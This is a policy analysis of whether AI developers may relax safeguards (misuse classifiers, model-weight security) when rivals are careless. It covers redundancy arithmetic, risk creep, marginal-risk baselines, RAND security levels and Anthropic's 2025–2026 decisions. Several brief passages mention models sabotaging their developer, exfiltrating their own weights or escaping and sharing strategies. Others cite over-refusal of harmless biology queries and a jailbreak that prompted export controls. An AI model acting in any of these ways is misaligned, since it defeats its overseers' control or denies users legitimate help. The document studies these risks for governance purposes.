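For the safeguard to be fully redundant, several things have to be true at once. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, list three conditions for two equally capable models. Attackers must know about the rival's risky model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using both models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. When a condition fails, the added risk goes up, as it does when the developer's model is more capable:

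| Change to the example | Expected successes, safeguard kept | Expected successes, safeguard relaxed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The developer's model is further ahead, with a 5% success rate | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 of the 100 attackers don't know about the rival's model or can't run it | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| The developer's product is so easy to use that it draws 50 more attempts | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
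| Using both models together raises the success rate to 4% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The developer's model is no better than the rival's, at 2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A developer can add risk even if its model is the weaker of the two. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know which model is riskiest and may use a better-known one instead. Suppose the developer's model gives only a 1% success rate, but 40 attackers would not consider using any other. Dropping the screening would then add 0.4 expected successes, even though a better model was available.

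Attackers must also be able to use the rival's model. OpenAI's trigger includes systems that a competitor has developed but not released, and outsiders cannot normally get help from those. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, uses a more suitable comparison. It allows lower security when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of "publicly available models that have weaker security".

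In the substitution case, a developer can sometimes relax its safeguards partway without adding any risk. If weaker screening let attackers succeed 2% of the time with the developer's model, they would do no better than with the rival's. This is probably the best argument for a relative floor. But the floor would have to compare how much help attackers can get from each model with its safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI's floor compares how protective the safeguards are. Suppose one company's screening cuts attackers' success rate with its model from 10% to 3%, and its rival's screening cuts the rate with a weaker model from 4% to 2%. The first company has the stronger screening, but attackers would still choose its model.

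### When each model can cause harm by itself

For other harms, such as a model sabotaging the company that uses it, each model is a separate source of danger because no attacker is choosing between models.

Suppose the rival's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The developer's has a 0.5% chance with the safeguard and a 2% chance without it, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

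- 1 − (0.98 × 0.995) = 2.49% if the developer keeps the safeguard
- 1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96% if it relaxes the safeguard

Relaxing the safeguard adds 1.47 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With a perfectly safe rival it would have added 1.5, so the rival's laxity removes only about 2% of the safeguard's value. This is because the safeguard makes no difference only when the rival causes a catastrophe anyway, which happens in 2% of cases.

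A rival's conduct would have to be extremely dangerous to make much difference here. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post attacking the concept, gives an example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough. The overall chance of doom is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds just 2.88 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but a developer that used this argument to relax a safeguard would have to say that it expected a catastrophe either way.

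The assumption of independence also matters. The post's author replies that the risks from different projects are correlated, partly because they use similar technology. In the extreme case, both models would fail in exactly the same circumstances. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 2% whether or not the developer relaxed its safeguard, but relaxing it could lead to two catastrophes instead of one. Correlation would make the safeguard redundant only if the first catastrophe left nothing for the second to damage.

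Risks can also make each other worse. Williams and colleagues say that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second model could double that chance, and that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies. The 1.47-point figure could therefore be too high or too low, but the safeguard keeps most of its value at any plausible level of risk from the rival.

Accidents involving ordinary users usually also belong with the addition case. The brief's examples include adverse health advice and models that assist suicide attempts. Harm of this kind grows with the number of people exposed, and a rival's bad advice to its own users does not protect the developer's users.

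If a single safeguard protects against both kinds of harm, the developer should run the test for each route to harm and add up the results. The safeguard may be redundant against one kind of attacker but still be the main protection against something else.

### What the developer doesn't know about the rival

These examples assume that the developer knows how capable and how well guarded the rival's model is. Williams and colleagues divide the real task into three steps. The developer must find out whether the other model has passed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are equivalent, then show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk.

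The developer might make a mistake at each step, either by believing a rival's exaggerated claims about its model or by missing safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Both mistakes make it look safer than it is for the developer to relax its safeguards.

A developer that is unsure how weak its rival's safeguards are should include that uncertainty in its estimate of the harm from relaxing its own. In the substitution example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival's model is well screened. Relaxing adds 1 expected success if the rival's screening is weak and 3 if it is strong, for an average of 2. A company that simply assumed the screening was weak would estimate only half that harm, and it might be tempted to make that assumption just when it wanted to release something.

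In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects companies to rationalise as they rush to release models, so he wants the bar for loosening a safety threshold to be much higher when a decision that depends on it is pending. The same caution seems sensible for the redundancy test. Before any rival acts, a developer could write down its method and the evidence it would need.

### Whether the harm and the relaxation can be undone

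Two safeguards can deserve different treatment even if removing either would add the same risk, because the consequences of a mistake differ. The relevant questions are whether people could repair the harm and whether the developer could restore the safeguard.

The first question separates risks less than one might expect, because most risks in safety frameworks were included for being hard to reverse. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists instantaneous or potentially irreversible harm as one of four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework. OpenAI has a similar criterion for the capability areas it tracks. Some of these harms are still harder to repair than others. Engineers can usually restore a damaged computer network, but nobody can recall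 a new pathogen once it is spreading. Evidence that a safeguard is redundant should therefore be stronger when the harm is harder to repair.

The second question separates safeguards more clearly. A developer can turn screening back on for a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights once copies are in circulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) discuss this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for open-weight models, whose developers let the public download the weights. A developer and its distributors can stop further downloads, but users can still keep and share the copies they already have.

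Suppose a developer concludes that relaxing a safeguard won't add any successful attacks, but it actually adds one a year. If the developer notices after three months and restores the safeguard, the mistake causes an expected 0.25 successful attacks. If it can't restore the safeguard and attackers use the model for five years, the same mistake causes an expected 5, which is 20 times as many.

Redundancy can also be temporary. In the substitution example, if the rival fixes its model, the developer's safeguard goes back to preventing 3 expected successes instead of 1. The developer can then restore its safeguard, unless it has given it up permanently.

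### When five developers reason alike

A developer can pass the redundancy test honestly and still contribute to a large increase in risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the combined chance about 2.5%. Each considers an increase of less than half a percentage point too small to be meaningful, and each relaxes a safeguard, adding 0.4 points to its own risk.

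No developer has broken its own rule, but the combined chance has risen from about 2.5% to 4.4%. If all five do the same again from that new level, it reaches 6.3%. A developer that judges its contribution as a share of existing risk will also find each round easier to justify, because an extra 0.4 points is 16% of the original total but only 9% of the total after the first round.

The same thing can happen when models are substitutes. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time with the best model available to them. One developer releases a model that raises the rate to 2.2%, the next raises it to 2.4%, and so on until the fifth raises it to 3%. Each release adds 0.2 expected successes per 100 attempts over the one before, and together the five add 1, as much as the single unscreened release in the original example.

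The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual erosion of safeguards "risk creep". Williams and colleagues distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company's lapse leads many others to lower their safeguards at once. Risk creep may be harder to stop because no single decision looks unreasonable.

The redundancy test can give an answer of exactly zero and still be misleading. Williams and colleagues borrow an example from asbestos law. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected him, he would still have been exposed at the other four. Each owner can therefore say that its failure made no difference, although the owners together caused the disease. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold each of them liable anyway.

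The simplest correction is to ask what would happen if every developer in the same position did the same thing. In the five-developer example, this means comparing the limit with roughly 2 points instead of 0.4. How many developers to count is a matter of judgement, but counting only oneself is almost certainly wrong because the clause is based on companies reacting to one another.

Anthropic already reports something similar. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic commits to assessing both the risk its systems add to those of other developers and the risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices like its own, which it calls "absolute" risk. The August report also covers both, as thezvi notes with approval. Absolute risk is useful for catching small increments, but it isn't an estimate of the risk the world actually faces, since some of Anthropic's competitors may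 be less careful.

### What counts as the baseline

How quickly small increments accumulate depends partly on the baseline, the situation with which a developer compares its model. In the substitution example, the developer's unscreened model adds 3 expected successes if attackers would otherwise have no model, and 1 if they would otherwise have the rival's. Both figures are correct, and much of the argument about marginal risk is over which one should count.

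The idea became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of these models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
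3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this method to seven earlier studies and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but a considerable amount in fake sexual images of real people. The cybersecurity finding depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. After Astra, a developer could hardly rely on that assumption without rechecking it, so findings of low added risk should be dated.

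Kapoor and colleagues' method assesses whether open release makes misuse easier. They also say that it is not a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, account for unknown dangers, or make companies coordinate. Using it to justify dropping a safeguard because a competitor has dropped one extends it considerably beyond its original purpose.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with both existing tools and proprietary models. An open model that only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little risk, while one that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive checks. Accessibility matters because an open model that merely matches a closed model with strong screening could still give attackers something they couldn't get before. The framework also warns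 that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, since users can later train away a model's protections.

For closed models, developers mostly disagree about whether the baseline should move. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look like a safe increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

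The Frontier Model Forum compares a fixed historical baseline with a moving one. A fixed baseline gives everyone a clear and consistent standard, but it could handicap a developer whose competitors are less strict, and it ignores changes in the world that may have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline accounts for those changes, but it allows risk creep and lets an irresponsible developer shift the standard for everyone else. The Forum considers the problem unresolved.

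A drafter can use different baselines for different purposes. A fixed baseline can set capability thresholds, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but current conditions are a better baseline for deciding whether a safeguard still prevents anything.

### Whether a high baseline can justify adding to it

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they could disagree about what a developer may do when the existing risk is already too high.

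The argument for allowing some relaxation is that a safeguard should make people safer. Williams and colleagues describe the companies' reasoning that a developer shouldn't spend time and money on measures that don't make the world appreciably safer, when it might do more good by spending them on something else. Another argument concerns the developer's wider influence. One commenter on *marginal risk is bs* says that people who build advanced AI rely on the belief that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome overall, rather than on their contribution to the risk being small. That is close to Anthropic's argument that the least careful companies would set the pace if the responsible ones stopped.

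Critics answer that other people's recklessness is usually no excuse for endangering the public. For example, *marginal risk is bs* describes a laboratory so badly run that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and argues that this wouldn't become acceptable if another laboratory were equally bad. It also argues that the concept of marginal risk discourages cooperation, because it makes an intolerable collective outcome look like a series of reasonable choices. Williams and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

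I think the two sides are partly talking about different cases.

The laboratories are an example of addition. Together they have a 1.99% chance of starting a pandemic each month, so the second adds almost its full 1%, and the redundancy test counts against it even without a moral argument. The defenders' reasoning works best for substitution, where an attacker turned away by one company can go to another.

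A disagreement remains about the addition case when the total is already intolerable. Suppose society would accept a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe at most, and the rival alone now poses 4%. The developer has three options, using the same figures for its own risk as before:

| What the developer does | Combined yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stops operating | 4.00% |
| Continues with the safeguard | 4.48% |
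| Continues without the safeguard | 5.92% |

All three are above the limit, so the limit can't help the developer choose between them. A critic would say the developer should stop, because it has no right to add to a risk that is already too high. A defender would say that stopping lowers the risk by only 0.48 points, and that the developer's safety research or influence on policy might lower it by more. That argument is reasonable if the benefits are real, though the company making it has an obvious interest in believing they are.

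But that argument supports only continuing to operate. Relaxing the safeguard is a separate step that adds another 1.44 points to the risk. To justify that step, the developer would have to show that it could not stay competitive with the safeguard in place, and that staying competitive would reduce the risk by more than relaxing the safeguard added.

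## Deciding on model weight security

A developer that relaxes its weight security can tighten it again, but it can't get back a model that somebody stole in the meantime.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, or basic structure, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

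The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Classifiers and account bans work only on the developer's own servers. The stolen model may still refuse some requests because of how the developer trained it, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't monitor the copy, correct it or withdraw it. By RAND's count, the weights of at least one leading model, and possibly two, have already leaked beyond recovery. (A model might also copy its own weights out of the company, which is mainly a problem for internal-use controls.)

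### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Keeping weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
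| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

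One way SL4 protects model weights is by limiting how fast data can leave. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection makes them hard to steal. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

SL4 also requires confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a processor is using them. The developer would have to ban personal devices near the weights, audit the code in its hardware, vet its investors and maintain four independent layers of security. RAND expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the lower levels.

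Nobody can be sure that these measures would work. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and warns that strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. A clause that lets a developer relax only a few security controls may therefore weaken security more than it appears to, because a thief needs only one way in.

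### What developers claim

Developers' public descriptions of their security don't correspond exactly to RAND's levels. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic hopes and expects that its ASL-3 measures will remain sufficient for this, but doesn't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness. ASL-3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers as SL3, except for some insiders. OpenAI's governance framework lists its security measures but doesn't specify which attackers they would stop.

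The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that frontier developers do not state their RAND levels publicly. The speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few doing some of SL4. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that a frontier developer could feasibly keep a promise of SL3 and would need to do a lot of new work to keep a promise of SL4.

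### Applying the redundancy test

A rival's carelessness makes a developer's weight security redundant only if it gives the same thieves equally useful weights. Weak screening doesn't, because an attacker who uses a rival's unscreened model still depends on the rival's servers, and the rival can start screening at any time. Yet a rival's weak screening could be enough to trigger section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, which probably allows OpenAI to relax weight security.

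Securing model weights is most clearly redundant when a rival publishes its own. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public. If the rival's published model is as capable as the developer's, a thief gains little by stealing the developer's weights.

In other cases, the theft adds the difference in capability. Suppose people who want to build a weapon make 100 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 3% of the time with the developer's stolen model, 2% of the time with the rival's and never without a model. A theft from the developer would then add the following over five years:

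| Situation | Expected successes added by the theft |
|---|---|
| Nobody has stolen the rival's weights | 15 |
| Thieves already have the rival's weights, and no better model leaks for five years | 5 |
| Thieves already have the rival's weights, and after six months they get another model as good as the developer's | 0.5 |
| Thieves already have a rival's model as good as the developer's | 0 |

These figures apply if a theft occurs. If relaxing security raised the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, the expected harm from relaxing it would be a tenth as large.

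The result can't be zero for the leading developer, because every other model is weaker than its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a thief who already had the second-best American model would gain a few months by stealing the best one, and a Chinese developer might gain up to a year.

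A thief can keep stolen weights forever, but they stop giving an advantage once equally good weights are available elsewhere. However, a thief who wants to build AI could use the stolen model to speed up research, and the resulting head start might last well beyond that point.

For a developer far behind the leader, strict protection of model weights achieves little if thieves can already get better weights elsewhere. A drafter can allow for this by exempting models no more capable than those whose weights are already public. This exemption is much narrower than one for any model whose rivals have poor security.

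### Whether to fix the level, and how high

Theft of model weights can't be undone, which is a strong reason to put weight security in the fixed core. A developer might plan to relax security for only three months, but a theft during those months would have lasting effects. Restoring security can also be slow, particularly if the company has to redesign its data centres.

The harm would also spread well beyond the competition that triggered the clause. If one American company weakens its security because another has done so, foreign intelligence agencies and criminal groups would probably benefit most. Anthropic would find this especially hard to defend, because Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

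A developer already has commercial reasons to protect its weights, because most of what it spent on training went into them. A promise to maintain ordinary commercial security should therefore add little to its spending. But those commercial reasons probably don't justify as much security as the public needs. A foreign agency that stole a model for military use might never take a customer from the company, so the company would bear only a small part of the damage.

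Most of the case against keeping weight security fixed is about the higher levels. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures in SL4 and SL5 that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to perhaps the low tens of people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A company that slowed its research by adopting such measures might fall behind less careful rivals, which is the outcome Anthropic fears.

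In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to test how much productivity it would lose. The prototype did not include matching physical protections. Anthropic planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

Developers may be unable to honestly promise SL5, the highest security level. RAND considered it out of reach in 2024, and security specialists are still working out what it would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only the first revision of a detailed standard. A developer that fixed SL5 as its minimum today would be in breach immediately.

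Even perfect weight security wouldn't stop thieves from taking the research ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these ideas. This weakens the case for very costly weight security but doesn't remove it, because ideas alone don't provide a finished model.

These objections are good reasons not to fix SL5, and they make the decision on SL4 difficult. They are much weaker against SL3, which many frontier developers may already be close to reaching.

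### Which insiders count: the May 2025 change

A developer can weaken a security standard without a competitor-conditional clause, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Until then, its ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to withstand. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic counted as sophisticated any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, so ASL-3 no longer had to withstand theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights.

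Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one trick that defeats the safeguards on many requests) was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights would not change that risk much. For automated research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. In its version history, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

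Critics replied that people might steal a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that copies could then reach someone who wanted a weapon. They also thought a model able to automate junior researchers' work would be dangerous in the hands of a less careful developer or a hostile state. And they argued that excluding privileged employees weakens protection against outsiders too, because criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. RAND's analysis supports this last point because it treats protection against insiders as a way to stop attackers who pose as them.

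Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The timing added to some critics' suspicion that the company could not meet its earlier standard, though they acknowledged that it might have complied through temporary measures. In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans to remove standing high-level access and to require approval from several people for access to weights. The change narrowed what Anthropic promised to withstand, but it doesn't show that the company dropped those controls.

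Anthropic's reasoning is plausible if the only concern is amateur weapon-makers. It is weaker for automated research, because a state or rival company would want to steal a model that speeds up AI development.

The change still matters because Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts the security controls in those protections among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. But Anthropic made that promise after narrowing the standard, so the promise doesn't cover the insiders it had excluded. The current policy recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, once AI can automate research. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed this and the recommendation of SL4. However, both are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't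 commit to following them if competitors don't.

If a clause defines its floor as "our current protections", the floor includes every exception those protections already have. A drafter who wants to fix the level of weight security should therefore name the attackers that security must stop, including employees with access to the weights.

### The six-week delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was mainly to allow time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

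This decision was separate from Anthropic's pause in releasing new models, which it made because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Delaying training makes particular sense for weight security because a model is worth stealing as soon as training has made it useful, long before any release.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic accepted the delay without any assurance that its competitors would wait, which counts against the idea that competition always prevents a developer from putting weight security first.

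The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for their later training. Another thought such a pretence would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though many things affect a share price.

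The delay is also better evidence of good intentions than of a fixed core. Anthropic has not committed to a public security level that it must reach before training begins. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Nobody outside the company can check that condition, and it doesn't apply to the model after this one.

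Anthropic's schedule also doesn't match its recommendations. Its policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, and Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could do this as soon as early 2027. But the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by then. If training starts in January, that will be about six months before the target date.

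Amodei has proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The law would impose the same delay on Anthropic's American competitors, so a company would lose less by waiting.

### When the level depends on who is regulated

Anthropic recommends guarding model weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. The security a developer needs therefore also depends on which other developers are inside the regime, since members need not protect their weights from one another.

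The reasoning is that a theft does less public harm if the thief has to follow the same safety rules as the victim. The thief would still have to screen and monitor the model and protect it from further theft. The victim would lose valuable property, but the model's dangerous capabilities would remain under those controls.

Suppose another American developer, a criminal group and a foreign intelligence agency might each try to steal a developer's model weights. A strong American law might remove the threat from the other developer, but the foreign agency would remain a threat, so the developer would still need SL4 or more. The requirement could fall to about SL3 only if a credible international regime also bound the foreign government. A purely domestic regime would therefore save developers much less on security than the wording might suggest.

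Much depends on the word "credible" here, and Anthropic doesn't define it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework that would class the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. That would be useful in a regime, but a drafter would also need to know who inspects the developers and what happens to one that steals weights. A regime can also collapse faster than a developer can rebuild its security, so it would be safer to lower the requirement only after the regime had worked for some time, and to keep the stronger protections ready for use.

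This kind of dependence still allows an absolute floor, as long as the floor covers attackers who would remain under any regime. Criminals and malicious employees would still be a threat if the developer's competitors followed safety rules. A developer can therefore fix protection against them at roughly SL3, including the employees whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. Protection against states would be added to this floor, at a level that depends on the model's capabilities and on which states remain outside the regime.

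Under such a rule, a rival's carelessness can never lower the security requirement. A rival that abandons the regime becomes another possible thief, so the developer needs at least as much security as before.

The choice is harder when a developer's next model requires SL4 and the developer has not reached it. It can delay training, as Anthropic did for six weeks, or go ahead with weaker protection. If it wants the freedom to go ahead because a rival is catching up, it should state this openly in the clause and limit that freedom to the protections above SL3.

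## Deciding on safeguards against catastrophic misuse

A developer can restore weakened misuse safeguards within days, but it can never recover stolen weights. Attackers who get no help from one model can also turn to another. Misuse safeguards are therefore the most likely of the three families to become redundant because of a rival's carelessness. Whether they do depends on what they block, what drawbacks they have and how good the unguarded alternatives are.

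### The parts of a misuse safeguard

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are a good example because Anthropic described them in some detail when it activated them in May 2025. At first, their classifiers covered only biological weapons.

The classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and block dangerous information. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible. It used this list, which it calls a constitution, to generate artificial examples of each group, and trained the classifiers on those. The middle group probably matters most to customers, since a classifier trained without examples of legitimate virology would likely block it.

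The screening is deliberately narrow because Anthropic's outside experts thought most of the danger came from help with long, difficult processes that require repeated interactions. The classifiers are not meant to block every commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, though they often block such facts.

Several other measures support the classifiers:

- Red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards on Anthropic's behalf, both before and after release.
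- A bug bounty, with substantial rewards for the most serious weaknesses.
- Offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards. It can use slower and more accurate methods than the classifiers, but it can't stop an answer in time.
- Threat intelligence from specialist firms, which watch public forums and black markets for signs that somebody has found a weakness.
- Access controls, which exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking.

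When its bug bounty or monitoring reveals a weakness, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. A developer that kept its classifiers but ended its bug bounty and monitoring would appear to have kept the safeguard, but it would gradually lose track of whether the classifiers still worked. A clause that fixes only "classifiers" therefore lets a developer relax much of the protection.

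Anthropic's current policy avoids this problem by naming most of these parts in its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections. It uses the robustness of Anthropic's first classifiers as the minimum, so Anthropic can change how the classifiers work as long as they stay at least that robust. This flexibility has turned out to matter a great deal for the cost.

### What the safeguards cost

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For the original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers estimated overhead from the average length of requests and answers in 1,000 sampled Claude.ai exchanges, pricing both the classifiers and the guarded model at Anthropic's list prices. The percentage therefore depends on the guarded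 model's price, and the same classifiers would add proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need. Anthropic began with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which used about 50% more compute than the first generation. It then put a lighter classifier in front, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the heavier one. Together with other efficiencies, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. In the final design, the first check is a probe, which needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already made.

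| Design | Compute overhead | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | about 36% | |
| Two stages | about 7% | |
| Two stages with a probe, 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% |

The middle two overheads are rough calculations from the ratios in the paper, and the others are Anthropic's figures. Out of a million harmless requests, the first generation would have wrongly refused 3,800 and the latest 500.

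These savings weaken the commercial argument for relaxing this safeguard. In early 2025, dropping classifiers to match a careless rival might have cut a company's computing bill by about a fifth, but dropping the 2026 system would cut it by about 1%.

The averages hide a much larger cost for specialists, however. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked Claude models to assess biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. Yet the two models refused similar shares of the toxins, 82.8% and 76.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of Sonnet's extra caution therefore seems to have bought little protection. (The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either, so its zero rate of wrongful refusals is no achievement.)

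Safeguards that cover more subjects also inconvenience customers more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session contains many requests and users whose questions are rerouted still get an answer. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

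The next version's scores show roughly how much the rerouting affects performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos scores 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scores 55.8%. The safeguards seem to lower Fable's score by about five points, though it still scores well above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gets 37.3%. A developer with such a lead can accept the loss more easily than one that is level with its rivals.

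Weak safeguards can also be expensive. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak prompted the United States to impose export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. A developer that relaxes its screening to win customers from a careless rival risks losing whole markets if the government reacts the same way.

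### Open-weight models as the real test

Open-weight models are the strongest real-world case for redundancy. Users can train away the refusals the developer built in, and the developer can't screen or ban anyone who runs a copy on their own machines. The redundancy also lasts, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

Open models still tend to trail the best closed ones. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Because several Chinese developers publish their weights, this suggests that open models are about a year behind at most. A developer should measure the gap separately in each dangerous field, because a model can match another at general tasks and still be much less useful to an attacker.

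If open models trailed closed ones by six months, they would match Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, in about May 2027. Until then, its safeguards would deny attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Safeguards on a closed model that is already a year old have probably lost most of that value.

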